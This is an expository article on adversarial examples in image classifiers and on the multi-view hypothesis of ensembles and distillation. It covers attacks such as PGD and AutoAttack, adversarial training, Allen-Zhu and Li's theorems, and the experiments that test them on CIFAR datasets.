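# The multi-view hypothesis as an explanation of adversarial examples, and how it is tested

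## What are adversarial examples, and what is a view of the data?

The multi-view hypothesis holds that a photograph usually contains several separate clues, or views, each enough on its own to identify what it shows, and that a neural network learns only some of them in training. *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) proposed the hypothesis to explain why averaging the outputs of several networks gives better answers than any one network gives alone. The paper was not about adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered very slightly, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network misclassifies them. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (Zhou and Pei, 2025) later used the hypothesis to explain why training a network to withstand such images makes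 it worse at classifying ordinary ones.

### How an attack finds an adversarial example

An image classifier is a function that takes an image as a list of numbers and returns a probability for each class, using many adjustable numbers called weights. Most experiments on this subject use CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cars, cats, frogs and ships. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the classifier receives 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to between 0 and 1.

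Write $x$ for an image, $c^*$ for its correct class and $p(c \mid x)$ for the probability that the network gives to class $c$. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define an adversarial attack as a search for a perturbation $\delta$ that meets two conditions:

$$\arg\max_{c}\, p(c \mid x+\delta) \neq c^* \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\|_p \leq \epsilon.$$

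The left-hand condition is that the most probable class for the altered image is a wrong one. The right-hand condition keeps the alteration within a budget $\epsilon$. For CIFAR-10, the usual measure of the alteration is the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single number, and the usual budget is 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change all 3,072 values at once, each by at most 8 levels up or down, or about 3% of the range.

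Random noise of this size seldom does much harm. The attacker has to choose the direction of the change, and the network's own gradient supplies it. In ordinary training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct class. An attacker does the reverse, holding the weights fixed and adjusting the image to raise the loss. The standard procedure is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, write as a repeated update:

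$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{\mathcal{S}(x)}\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^{(t)}), y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, $y$ is the correct label and $L$ is the loss. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each of the 3,072 values, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so each value moves by the same step $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ returns any value that is more than 8/255 from the original to that limit. With a step of 2/255, a value that starts at its original level and moves the same way each time reaches the limit after four steps. Later steps still matter, because the best direction for one value can reverse once the others have moved.

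PGD can miss misclassified versions of an image that lie close by, because its step size may not suit the network or the gradient around the image may be almost flat. AutoAttack, now the standard test, runs four attacks, including modified versions of PGD and a "black-box" attack that uses the network's outputs instead of its gradient. An image passes only if all four attacks fail on it. According to the paper that introduced *RobustBench*, the main public leaderboard, AutoAttack gave a stricter result than the original publication for almost every defence in a large comparison.

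How much stricter AutoAttack is than PGD depends on the network. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts the usual difference at about one percentage point. But *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a difference of almost nine points for a network trained with a fast, low-compute defence, which scored 51.31% under 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. Robust accuracy is therefore hard to interpret unless the attack is named.

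### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and adversarial training

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. The budget includes making no change, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

Researchers can't try every perturbation, so they count the images on which their attacks fail. Salvatore and colleagues point out that this count gives an upper bound on robustness, since a stronger attack may still succeed. For example, RobustBench lists the MeanSparse defence at 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but at 73.10% after an adaptive attack, one designed specifically for that defence.

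Ordinary training on clean images gives no protection by this measure. RobustBench lists a network trained this way at 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy.

The most successful remedy is adversarial training, in which the network trains on perturbed images and the perturbations are made afresh against its current weights. In the notation of Bartoldson and colleagues, the aim is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big], \qquad \mathcal{S}=\{\delta : \|\delta\|_\infty \leq 8/255\}.$$

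It is easiest to read from the inside out:

- $f_\theta(x+\delta)$ is the network's output for image $x$ with perturbation $\delta$ added, and $L$ is the loss of that output against the correct label $y$.
- $\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}$ picks the perturbation with the highest loss from the set $\mathcal{S}$ of all those within the budget. PGD finds an approximate answer.
- $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}$ is the average over labelled images from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. In practice this is an average over the training set.
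- $\min_\theta$ is the usual business of training, which adjusts the weights to make that average small.

Clean training uses the same formula with $\delta$ fixed at zero. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that the inner maximisation, when done with a ten-step attack, makes each training iteration take nine times as much computation. Many researchers also use a variant called TRADES, whose loss has one term for clean images, one for perturbed images, and a weight that balances the two.

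The highest AutoAttack accuracy reported for a non-randomised network on CIFAR-10 is MeanSparse's 75.28%, which an adaptive attack reduced to 73.10%. The next highest is 74.97%, reported in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025). They trained a large vision transformer, a type of network adapted from language processing, on both real and synthetic images. Their result is not on the RobustBench leaderboard, where the top entry is 73.71%. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% for a network that behaves randomly each time it runs, but under a different test, a version of AutoAttack for randomised networks. Huang and colleagues note that RobustBench excludes such defences because adaptive attacks frequently break them.

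A perfect score is probably out of reach for any network, because some attacked images no longer fit their original labels. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the images that AutoAttack had produced against their best network, and the people classified only about 90% of them correctly. In roughly a tenth of cases, the perturbation had changed the picture too much for the original label to fit. A perturbation within the 8/255 budget is therefore not always too small to matter, although this is far from the main problem for a network that scores 75%.

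Making a network robust also lowers its accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks, with a mean clean accuracy of 87.49% and a mean robust accuracy of 53.44%. For 41 of them, Bunzel found a published clean-training result for exactly the same architecture, and the robust versions were on average 7.92 percentage points less accurate on clean images. Differences in training recipe account for some of this gap, because the baselines come from other people's training runs. The loss has shrunk for the best robust networks. The transformer of Wu and colleagues reaches 95.76% clean accuracy, which is higher than that of the cleanly trained network on RobustBench but lower than the 99.50% of the best cleanly trained network in Bunzel's comparison.

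### Soft labels, teachers and students

In both kinds of training so far, the label $y$ is a hard label, which names a single class. If the classes are car, cat and frog, the hard label of a car photograph is (1, 0, 0). A soft label spreads the probability across the classes, for instance (0.87, 0.12, 0.02) after rounding, and usually comes from another network. Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, to match the soft labels that another network or group of networks, the teacher, produces for the same images.

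A number called the temperature controls how widely the soft label spreads. Before a network outputs probabilities it computes a raw score $z_i$ for each class, and the probabilities follow from

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $T$ is the temperature. Suppose the teacher's raw scores for the car photograph are 4 for car, 2 for cat and 0 for frog. Then the soft label depends on $T$ as follows.

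| Temperature | Car | Cat | Frog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.0003 |
| 1 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |

A low temperature brings the soft label close to the hard label, and a high temperature flattens the soft label. The order of the classes is the same at every temperature.

The difference matters for a student that already gets the image right. If the student outputs (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), its cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classification, is 0.02 against the hard label, so further training on that label would change almost nothing. Against the soft label at temperature 2, the same output has a loss of about 1.56, while a student that matched the teacher exactly would have 0.83. Training on the soft label therefore keeps pushing the student to give "cat" some probability on this car. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a good teacher does this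 because a car's headlights can look a little like a cat's eyes. A teacher that has learned to detect cat's eyes will respond faintly to the headlights, and a student can match that response only by learning to detect something similar.

Adversarial distillation combines distillation with adversarial training. The student trains on perturbed images, as in the min-max formula, and the teacher's soft label replaces or supplements the label $y$.

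### Features and views

In the multi-view hypothesis, a feature is a pattern in the data that is associated with a class, whether or not the network learns to detect it. A view is a feature, or a set of features, that is enough by itself to recognise the class. Allen-Zhu and Li use the example of a car, which can be recognised by its wheels, its headlights or its windows. Most photographs of cars show all of these, but some do not. For example, the wheels may not be visible when the car faces the camera.

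An image that shows several views of its class is a multi-view sample, and an image that shows only one of them strongly is a single-view sample. A network that has learned only wheels will do well on the multi-view samples and fail on a car from the front, unless it has memorised that very picture. (Allen-Zhu and Li turn this into a formal data model with two features per class, and their theorems rest on it.)

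The word "view" has a different meaning in "multi-view learning", where it is typically a separate source of data about one object, such as a second camera or a photograph's caption. Whoever collects the data knows which view is which. Here, all the views are in a single image and nobody marks them. The view is the wheels, not the camera angle, although the angle determines whether the wheels are visible.

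The definition doesn't require a view to survive an attack. Wheels are large, so a person can still see them after a change of 8/255, but a faint texture could also identify a class, and a perturbation of that size might erase it. Researchers call predictive features robust if they withstand small perturbations and non-robust if they don't.

### Two puzzles

Adversarial examples are puzzling because they fool networks that have learned their task well from clean images. A network with 94.78% clean accuracy must have learned something real about cars. If it learned to recognize wheels, and the wheels are still plainly visible after the attack, it is surprising that its answer changes, and more surprising that an attack succeeds on every test image.

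Several rival explanations exist, and some don't involve views, such as the geometric one from Salvatore and colleagues. They estimated the effective dimension of the set of all inputs that a cleanly trained network confidently assigns to a given class, and got about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for the real photographs of a class. A region that fills nearly the whole space passes close to every image, so a small change to an image is enough to move it into the region. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had regions of lower dimension. This explanation describes well where the wrong answers lie, but not why training on ordinary photographs should produce such regions. An account of what the network learns, view by view, might explain this.

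The other puzzle is whether clean training can help adversarial training. Zhou and Pei describe how researchers who tried this reached opposite conclusions. Two methods, Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training (LBGAT) and Low Temperature Distillation (LTD), use a cleanly trained network's predictions as labels in adversarial training. Three others (ARD, IAD and RSLAD) distil a large robust network into a smaller one and avoid a clean network's predictions, which their designers consider harmful.

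The clean teacher seems to help. On RobustBench, LBGAT has 88.22% clean and 52.86% robust accuracy, while TRADES with the same architecture and budget has 84.92% and 53.08%. LBGAT's clean accuracy is over three points higher, with almost no loss of robustness, although the two training recipes may differ in other ways too. Yet the clean teacher itself would typically have a robust accuracy near zero, so it is hard to see what it could teach a student about withstanding attacks. Zhou and Pei think that adversarial training fails to learn some views that clean training finds, and that a clean teacher can supply them if the student is able to learn from its labels.

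## What does the multi-view hypothesis say about how networks learn?

Allen-Zhu and Li developed the multi-view hypothesis to explain ensembles and distillation, so their theorems concern errors on unaltered test images. How well the hypothesis applies to adversarial examples depends on the details of their original account, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2023.

*Three mysteries in deep learning*, a Microsoft blog post about the paper, describes the results that the multi-view hypothesis was meant to explain. If someone trains the same architecture ten times on CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, and changes only the random seed that determines the initial weights, each network fits the training images almost perfectly. Each also classifies about 81.5% of the test images correctly, with a standard deviation of only 0.16 points. Averaging the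 ten networks' outputs raises accuracy to 84.7%, and a single new network trained to match this average reaches 83.8%. Even a network trained to match just one other network of the same kind, a procedure known as self-distillation, reaches about 83.6%.

The student's gain is surprising because the student has the same architecture as the networks that scored 81.5% and is trained on the same images. Those networks could have represented the better solution too, but something about training on hard labels kept them from learning it.

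### Four features and two classes

Allen-Zhu and Li begin with a thought experiment involving two classes, each with two features. For example, class 1 could be cars, with wheels ($v_1$) and headlights ($v_2$), and class 2 could be cats, with eyes ($v_3$) and ears ($v_4$). Each class has three kinds of image.

| Share of the class | Cars show | Cats show |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | wheels and headlights | eyes and ears |
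| 10% | wheels only | eyes only |
| 10% | headlights only | ears only |

The features in the table have weight 1. Every image also contains a trace, with weight 0.1, of one feature from the other class. A typical car image is therefore

$$x = v_1 + v_2 + 0.1\,v_3 + \text{noise},$$

where each $v$ is a direction in the space of inputs and the noise is random and different in every image. The trace represents chance resemblances, like the one between headlights and a cat's eyes.

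80% of the images are multi-view and 20% are single-view. A network that detected all four features would classify every image correctly, but ordinary training on hard labels doesn't produce such a network.

### How training settles on one view

Before training, the weights are random. By chance, some neurons already respond a little to wheels and others respond a little to headlights, and the strongest response to one of the two will be slightly larger than the strongest response to the other. Training then magnifies the difference. If $a$ is the strongest response to a feature, each early training step changes it by roughly

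$$a \leftarrow a + \eta\, C\, a^{\,q-1}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $C$ depends on how often and how strongly the feature appears, and $q$ describes the shape of the activation function, which turns a neuron's input into its output. Allen-Zhu and Li mostly use $q = 4$, so the response grows at a rate proportional to its own cube.

Cubic growth turns a small head start into a rout. Suppose that $C$ is the same for both features, and that the response to wheels starts at 0.011 and the response to headlights at 0.010. When the response to wheels reaches 1, the response to headlights is still only about 0.024. A lead of 10% has become a lead of about forty to one. (If each response grew in proportion to its size instead of its cube, the lead would have stayed at 10%.)

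The network doesn't go on to learn headlights later, because the training images soon have little effect on its weights. With the cross-entropy loss, an image's effect on the weights for its own class is proportional to $1 - p(y \mid x)$, where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. With two classes, this factor is about 0.5 at the start of training. Once the network assigns the correct class a probability of 99.9%, the factor is 0.001, which alone makes the image's effect 500 times smaller.

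Consider a training set with 1,000 cars, and a seed that favours wheels:

1. The network learns to detect wheels. This is enough to classify 900 of the cars: the 800 that show both views and the 100 that show only wheels.
2. The pushes from those 900 images fade. Of these, 800 also show headlights and could have taught the network about them, but the network already classifies them correctly by a wide margin.
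3. The 100 cars that show only headlights are left. They are too few to teach the network a new view, so it memorises them individually, using the noise in each image.

The same thing happens with cats. The network ends with 100% training accuracy but 90% test accuracy, because a new image of a car that shows only headlights has different noise, so the noise the network memorised in training doesn't help classify it.

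The 90% figure includes every such car as an error. A two-class network would get some of them right by luck, since it sometimes has no evidence for either class. But the formal model has many classes, and an image contains traces of enough of them that some wrong class almost always scores higher than the right one.

Allen-Zhu and Li stress in the Microsoft post that a single network misses views because too little training data is left to learn them from, not because it lacks capacity. In their formal model, two neurons per class would be enough to detect both views, and the network has far more than that.

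### Why averaging helps

In the thought experiment, each network learns either wheels or headlights with probability one half, depending on its seed. The chance that ten independent networks all miss headlights is 1 in 1,024. If five of the ten have learned headlights, and the ensemble receives an image of a car that shows only headlights, plus a trace of a cat's ears, those five give "car" a score of 1. The other five, which learned wheels instead, give it 0, so the average is 0.5. The average score for "cat" is at most 0.1, even if all ten networks detect the ears, so the ensemble correctly classifies the image as a car.

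The multi-view hypothesis also explains why test accuracy varies so little between seeds. Whichever view a network learns, it misclassifies about half of the single-view images, so every network has nearly the same test accuracy. But networks that learned different views misclassify different images, so averaging their outputs can correct these errors.

### How a soft label teaches the missing view

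Suppose a student has learned to recognize cars by their wheels and cats by their eyes, and is given an image of a car with wheels, headlights and a trace of a cat's ears. The ensemble detects all three features, and its scores for car and cat are in proportion to (2, 0.1). The student's scores are in proportion to (2, 0), because it doesn't respond to ears.

The student gives a photograph of a car a lower "cat" score than the ensemble's soft label does. The only cat feature in the photograph is the trace of ears, so training the student to match the ensemble forces it to learn to detect ears.

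Soft labels also provide many more examples of the missing view. With hard labels, the student had only the 100 cat images in every 1,000 that show ears alone left to learn about ears from. With soft labels, it can also learn from every car image with a trace of ears, which adds 500 images for every 1,000 cars if traces of ears and eyes are equally common.

In the two-class version, every car image contains a trace of some cat feature, so the student could match the teacher by giving a small "cat" score to anything with wheels. In the formal model, traces of any given class appear in only a small fraction of the other classes' images. A student that linked wheels to cats would therefore be wrong about most cars. To match the teacher, it has to detect the trace.

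Allen-Zhu and Li use a slightly different example in the Microsoft post. The teacher labels a car "10% like a cat" because of its headlights, and the student is missing the headlight view, which belongs to the car. In the paper's example, the missing view belongs to the cat. The two versions are compatible, since cat images also contain traces of car features, but the theorems follow the paper's version, in which a student learns the missing views of one class largely from images of other classes.

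### The formal model

The full model has $k$ classes with two features each, $v_{j,1}$ and $v_{j,2}$ for class $j$. All $2k$ features are vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another. An image is a list of $k^2$ patches, comparable to the small squares of a photograph, and each feature that is present occupies a few of them. A patch that shows feature $v$ has the form

$$x_p = z_p\, v + \sum_{v'} \alpha_{p,v'}\, v' + \xi_p.$$

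- $z_p$ is the weight of the feature in this patch.
- The sum is "feature noise", a tiny amount of every feature, with each $\alpha_{p,v'}$ between 0 and $k^{-1.5}$.
- $\xi_p$ is random Gaussian noise, drawn afresh for each patch.

Patches without a main feature contain only the two kinds of noise. Multi-view and single-view samples differ in the total weight of each feature, summed over its patches.

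| Total weight of | Multi-view sample | Single-view sample |
|---|---|---|
| one view of the correct class | at least 1 | at least 1 |
| the other view of the correct class | at least 1 | about $\rho$, a small number |
| another class's feature, if present | at most 0.4 | at most $\Gamma$, a small number |

Each feature of another class is present with probability $s/k$, so an image contains about $2s$ of them. A fraction $\mu$ of images are single-view samples, and the first view is the strong one in half of these.

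The network computes a score for each class $i$:

$$F_i(X) = \sum_{r=1}^{m} \sum_{p} \phi\big(\langle w_{i,r},\, x_p\rangle\big).$$

Each class has $m$ neurons. The inner product $\langle w_{i,r}, x_p\rangle$ measures how well patch $x_p$ matches the weights of neuron $r$, the activation function $\phi$ turns this into a response, and the class's score is the sum of all its responses. $\phi$ is a smoothed version of the ReLU activation. It is zero for negative inputs, grows as the $q$th power for small positive inputs, and grows linearly for larger ones.

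The curved part of $\phi$ causes the winner-take-all competition between views. It also lets the network suppress feature noise, which a linear classifier can't do. Noise of up to $k^{-1.5}$ in each of $k^2$ patches can add up to $\sqrt{k}$, which exceeds a signal of about 1. With $q = 4$, the network raises each contribution to the fourth power before adding them up, so the total noise shrinks to the order of $k^{-4}$, apart from logarithmic factors.

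The proof also shows how the network memorises single-view images. Suppose a network has learned to recognise cars by their wheels, and a single-view car's strong view is headlights. The car still shows wheels with the small weight $\rho$, so the wheel-detecting neurons respond faintly to the patches that contain them. Gradient descent then adds the random noise in those patches to the neurons' weights. In a space with very many dimensions, the noise in one image is almost at right angles to the noise in any other, so this raises the score of that training image and hardly affects the rest.

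### The theorems

For a single network trained on hard labels, Allen-Zhu and Li prove that training accuracy reaches 100% and that the test error satisfies

$$\Pr_{(X,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,F_i(X) > F_y(X)\ \text{for some}\ i \neq y\,\big] \in [\,0.49\mu,\ 0.51\mu\,].$$

In words, the network misclassifies about half of the single-view samples and almost none of the multi-view ones. This holds with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of classes grows. They prove similar results for the other three procedures. The last column of the table gives each bound for the thought experiment, where $\mu$ is 0.2.

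| Procedure | Test error | With $\mu = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| One network, hard labels | $0.49\mu$ to $0.51\mu$ | about 10% |
| Ensemble of such networks | at most $0.01\mu$ | at most 0.2% |
| One student of the ensemble | at most $0.01\mu$ | at most 0.2% |
| Self-distillation | at most $0.26\mu$ | at most 5.2% |

(These are the figures from the paper's introduction. The formal statements give a tighter bound of $0.001\mu$ for the ensemble and its student.)

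If $L$ networks each independently learn one of two equally likely views, the chance that all of them miss a particular view is $1/2^L$, so together they misclassify about $\mu/2^L$ of the test images. That fraction is about $0.5\mu$ for one network, $0.25\mu$ for two, and $0.001\mu$ for ten.

Self-distillation is the case of two networks. In the version that Allen-Zhu and Li analyse, two networks with different seeds first train separately on hard labels, and then one of them (the student) continues training to match the other (the teacher). In about half of the classes, both networks had learned the same view, so the student gains nothing. In the other half they had learned different views, and the student ends up with both. It therefore learns about $1.5k$ of the $2k$ views. The teacher is no more accurate than the student was before distillation, and it helps only because it has learned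 some views that the student hasn't.

This result needs the extra assumption that the two views of a class appear with nearly equal strength in multi-view samples. If they don't, both networks will tend to learn the stronger view, and the student will gain less. *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) makes a more cautious claim about real networks than the theorems do, describing the multi-view hypothesis as a possible explanation of why distillation works so well.

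The soft labels in the proof differ from the usual ones. Allen-Zhu and Li cap the teacher's scores before turning them into probabilities, and every class with a feature in a multi-view sample reaches the cap. If an image shows both views of a car and traces of three other classes, the soft label gives all four classes 25% each. It lists every class that has left a trace in the image but doesn't indicate which one is correct. The student learns that from the hard label, which it trains on at the same time.

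With these labels, learning one view of a class does not stop the student from learning the other. When an image contains only one view of a class, a student that has not yet learned that view gives the class too little probability, and the error pushes it to learn the view. For any given view, this happens on about $s/k$ of the multi-view samples. The student therefore keeps learning both views of every class until it detects them strongly, whatever its seed.

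### What the theorems assume

The theorems describe a much simpler setting than a real image classifier. The network has only two layers and is trained by gradient descent with very small steps, each computed on the whole training set. A whole feature, such as a wheel, fits in a patch, so the network never has to assemble it from edges and curves. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that one can think of the patches as the output of a real network's earlier layers, which would already have assembled the features, but their proof doesn't cover how those layers learn.

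The assumption that features are at right angles to each other matters less. Allen-Zhu and Li make it to simplify the mathematics, and they say the proof extends easily to features that overlap slightly. They also use two views per class only for convenience. With more views, each network would learn some subset of them.

A more serious limitation is that the theorems hold only when the number of classes is "sufficiently large", which can mean very large. For example, ignoring logarithmic factors, the proof allows $\rho = k^{-0.2}$ and at most $k^{0.2}$ single-view samples per class in the training set. With 100,000 classes, the weak view in a single-view sample has a weight of 0.1, and each class has at most about ten such samples. With the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, each class has at most two or three such samples, and the weight is about 0.4, so the supposedly missing view is still clearly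 present. The theorems show that the mechanism is possible and work out its consequences in a limiting case, but experiments on real images are needed to establish whether it operates in a network trained on CIFAR-10.

The argument depends on the assumption that the data contain few single-view samples. The network stops at one view because, once it has learned that view, few images remain that it can't classify correctly. If half of all car images showed only headlights, their combined effect on training would last much longer, and the network would probably learn headlights as well as wheels.

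The two views of a class are symmetric in this model. Neither is a harder kind of feature to learn, so the random seed decides which one the network learns. Allen-Zhu and Li contrast this with earlier theoretical work in which one feature could only be memorised and the other generalised, so the learning rate determined which was learned first. Their theorem for single networks does allow one view to be consistently stronger in the images. The network still learns the weaker view with some seeds, but its initial response to that view must be sufficiently larger. For instance, if each view occupies one patch and headlights are 20% stronger than wheels, the network learns wheels only if its initial response to them is at least 44% larger than its response to headlights. Strength here means only the weight of a view in the image, and the model has no separate quantity for how easily a small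 perturbation could erase the view.

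## What is the evidence that real images have several views?

The multi-view hypothesis claims that most images contain several views and that each network learns only some of them, determined by the random seed. Evidence for one claim often doesn't support the other, and some of the best-known results show only that ensembles work. None of the tests of these claims used adversarial examples, so they don't measure robustness.

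### Is an ensemble just a larger network?

Ten networks have ten times as many weights as one, so an ensemble might do better simply because it is larger. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this by adding up the outputs of ten untrained networks and training the sum as a single model, with a single loss. The table shows their results on CIFAR-100 for two residual networks, a common design for image classification. In each name, the first number is the depth in layers and the second is the width relative to a standard network.

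| CIFAR-100 test accuracy | ResNet-28-2 | ResNet-16-10 |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 76.38% | 80.03% |
| Ensemble of ten | 81.13% | 83.18% |
| Sum trained jointly | 73.18% | 80.53% (six networks) |
| One student of the ensemble | 79.03% | 82.67% |

For the narrow architecture, the jointly trained sum is as large as the ensemble but almost eight points less accurate, so size alone can't explain the ensemble's advantage. According to the multi-view hypothesis, once any part of the sum has learned one view, little gradient remains for the other parts to learn the rest. The sum should then be about as accurate as one network, which is roughly what happened with the wide architecture. But the narrow sum was three points less accurate than one network, and missing views don't explain that.

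Jeffares, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, explain the failure of joint training without appealing to views. Joint training did worse than separate training in all eight of their set-ups on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Five small ResNets reached 68.10% accuracy when trained separately and 62.74% when trained jointly. The loss of an ensemble equals the average loss of its members minus a term for how much they disagree, so joint training rewards disagreement. The members can easily create disagreement by shifting their predictions in opposite directions, because the shifts cancel in the average. This works on the training images but not on new ones. Such collusion could explain why the narrow sum did worse than a single network, but not why separately trained networks complement each other so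 well.

The student in the last row is better evidence for the multi-view hypothesis, because it has the same architecture as the single network and still recovers more than half of the ensemble's gain. To show that this is unusual, Allen-Zhu and Li repeated the comparison with linear models that can't learn new features, because the random initial weights fix their features in advance. On CIFAR-10, one such model scored 69.15%, an ensemble of ten scored 73.29%, the jointly trained sum scored 74.71%, and a student of the ensemble scored only 68.82%. The ensemble benefits from having more features, and joint training uses them even better, but a single linear model can't absorb them, whereas a network that learns its own features can absorb much of what its ensemble has learned.

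Ensembles have a similar advantage in language models. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on a fixed set of 200 million tokens (short pieces of text). By extrapolation, they estimated that the loss would fall to 3.43 for a single model as its size grew without limit, and to 3.34 for an ensemble of 300-million-parameter models as the number of models grew without limit. A single student trained from eight such models kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the best single model of that size. Kim and colleagues cite the multi-view hypothesis as the reason but don't test it, and one of their findings fits it imperfectly. Changing only the order of the training data gave most of the benefit of an ensemble, as did changing only the initial weights. In Allen-Zhu and Li's proof, the benefit comes entirely from different initial weights,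 because every training step uses the whole training set and so the data have no order.

### Variance reduction

Allen-Zhu and Li reject the traditional explanation of ensembles, in which averaging cancels the errors in each network's predictions that depend on its seed. One of their reasons is that the accuracy of a single network hardly varies with the seed.

I don't think that argument works, because two networks can be equally accurate and still misclassify different images.

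Averaging removes variance in the predictions for each image, which can be large. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10, changing only the seed. Their accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, yet 36% of them classified one test image correctly and 61% classified another correctly.

Allen-Zhu and Li's control experiment is more persuasive. They drew inputs from Gaussian distributions, or mixtures of them, and used a small fixed network to assign each input to one of ten classes. They trained ten networks on these data. Accuracy varied more between seeds than on CIFAR-100, with a standard deviation of 0.5 to 1.0 points instead of 0.1 to 0.4, but averaging the networks hardly helped. Across 112 versions of the data, the best ensemble was never more than 0.9 points better than the best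 single network, and it was usually slightly worse.

This comparison slightly understates the ensembles' advantage, because the best of ten networks typically scores about one and a half standard deviations above the average of the ten. The ensembles may therefore have beaten a typical network by about a point. That is still much less than the three to five points they gained on CIFAR-100, so the gain must depend on something in the photographs. The experiment doesn't establish that multiple views are responsible, because random inputs differ from photographs in many other ways. A more direct test would be to plant several views in the same synthetic data and see whether the gain appears.

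### What students learn from their teachers

If distillation passes on the missing views, then ten students of the same ensemble should each have learned nearly every view, and averaging them should add little. Allen-Zhu and Li found that averaging the students still improved accuracy, but by less than averaging the original networks did. Their ResNet-28-2 students averaged 78.94% and an ensemble of them reached 80.35%, a gain of 1.4 points compared with 4.75 for the original networks. Across six architectures on CIFAR-100, the students' gain was between about a quarter and a half of the original networks' gain. But students that imitate the same teacher will tend to agree with each other whatever the teacher has learned, so other explanations of distillation would predict a similar result.

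*Revisiting Self-Distillation* tests a more specific prediction. If a student combines its teacher's views with some of its own, a student of that student should learn even more views. In the simplest version, with two equally likely views per class, the original network misses half the views, its student misses a quarter, the next student misses an eighth, and so on. Accuracy should keep rising, with each gain about half the size of the last.

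The experiment used three rounds of self-distillation on CIFAR-10 with two architectures, with and without strong data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images). The table shows the results when the hard labels had a weight of 0.2 in the student's loss.

| Network | Original | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 95.57% | 95.80% | 95.58% | 95.62% |
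| ResNet-18, augmented | 97.15% | 97.24% | 97.39% | 97.44% |
| VGG16 | 94.39% | 94.45% | 94.25% | 94.25% |
| VGG16, augmented | 96.19% | 96.36% | 96.33% | 96.29% |

With two other weights for the hard labels, there were twelve settings, and accuracy rose in every round in only two. On average it rose by 0.16 points in the first round and fell by 0.08 in the second, whereas it would have risen by 0.08 if the gain had halved. The standard deviation between runs was as high as 0.17, and each figure is an average of only three runs, so the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of 0.08. However, accuracy fell in the second round in all six settings without strong augmentation, by 0.19 points on average, which is harder to reconcile with students that accumulate views. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that the gains from repeated self-distillation soon became very small.

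*Revisiting Self-Distillation* proposes that students do better because they reach flatter minima, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. On CIFAR-10, the students became flatter in the first round but not in later rounds, and their accuracy followed a similar pattern. But the paper's results on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, don't fit this explanation. The first-round student was the most accurate network, at 95.94% against 95.23% for its teacher, yet it was less flat than its teacher on both of the paper's measures.

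### Removing most of a layer

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested for views inside a network. Each layer of an image classifier outputs a stack of channels, each a map of where some pattern appears in the image. They froze the early layers of a trained ResNet, removed most of the channels from the output of those layers, and trained new networks on the remaining channels.

Allen-Zhu and Li removed channels in two ways. In the "split" version, each of eight networks received a different eighth of the channels. In the "averaged" version, they merged the channels in groups of eight and gave all eight networks the same merged channels. For ResNet-28-4, cut after its first block of layers, splitting lowered a single network's accuracy from 79.10% to 76.88%, but the ensemble's only from 82.64% to 82.24%. They consider results like this strong evidence that an ensemble collects views that its individual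 members lack.

The averaged version gave less favourable results, particularly for narrow networks. The second column below shows the number of values each new network received, calculated from the layer sizes.

| Network and cut | Values received | Ensemble, all channels | Ensemble, split | Ensemble, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-28-2, second block | 2,048 | 79.63% | 78.20% | 72.90% |
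| ResNet-28-2, first block | 4,096 | 80.33% | 78.75% | 76.31% |
| ResNet-28-4, second block | 4,096 | 81.84% | 81.74% | 79.14% |
| ResNet-28-4, first block | 8,192 | 82.64% | 82.24% | 81.71% |
| ResNet-28-10, second block | 10,240 | 83.10% | 83.53% | 82.19% |
| ResNet-28-10, first block | 20,480 | 84.05% | 83.51% | 83.69% |

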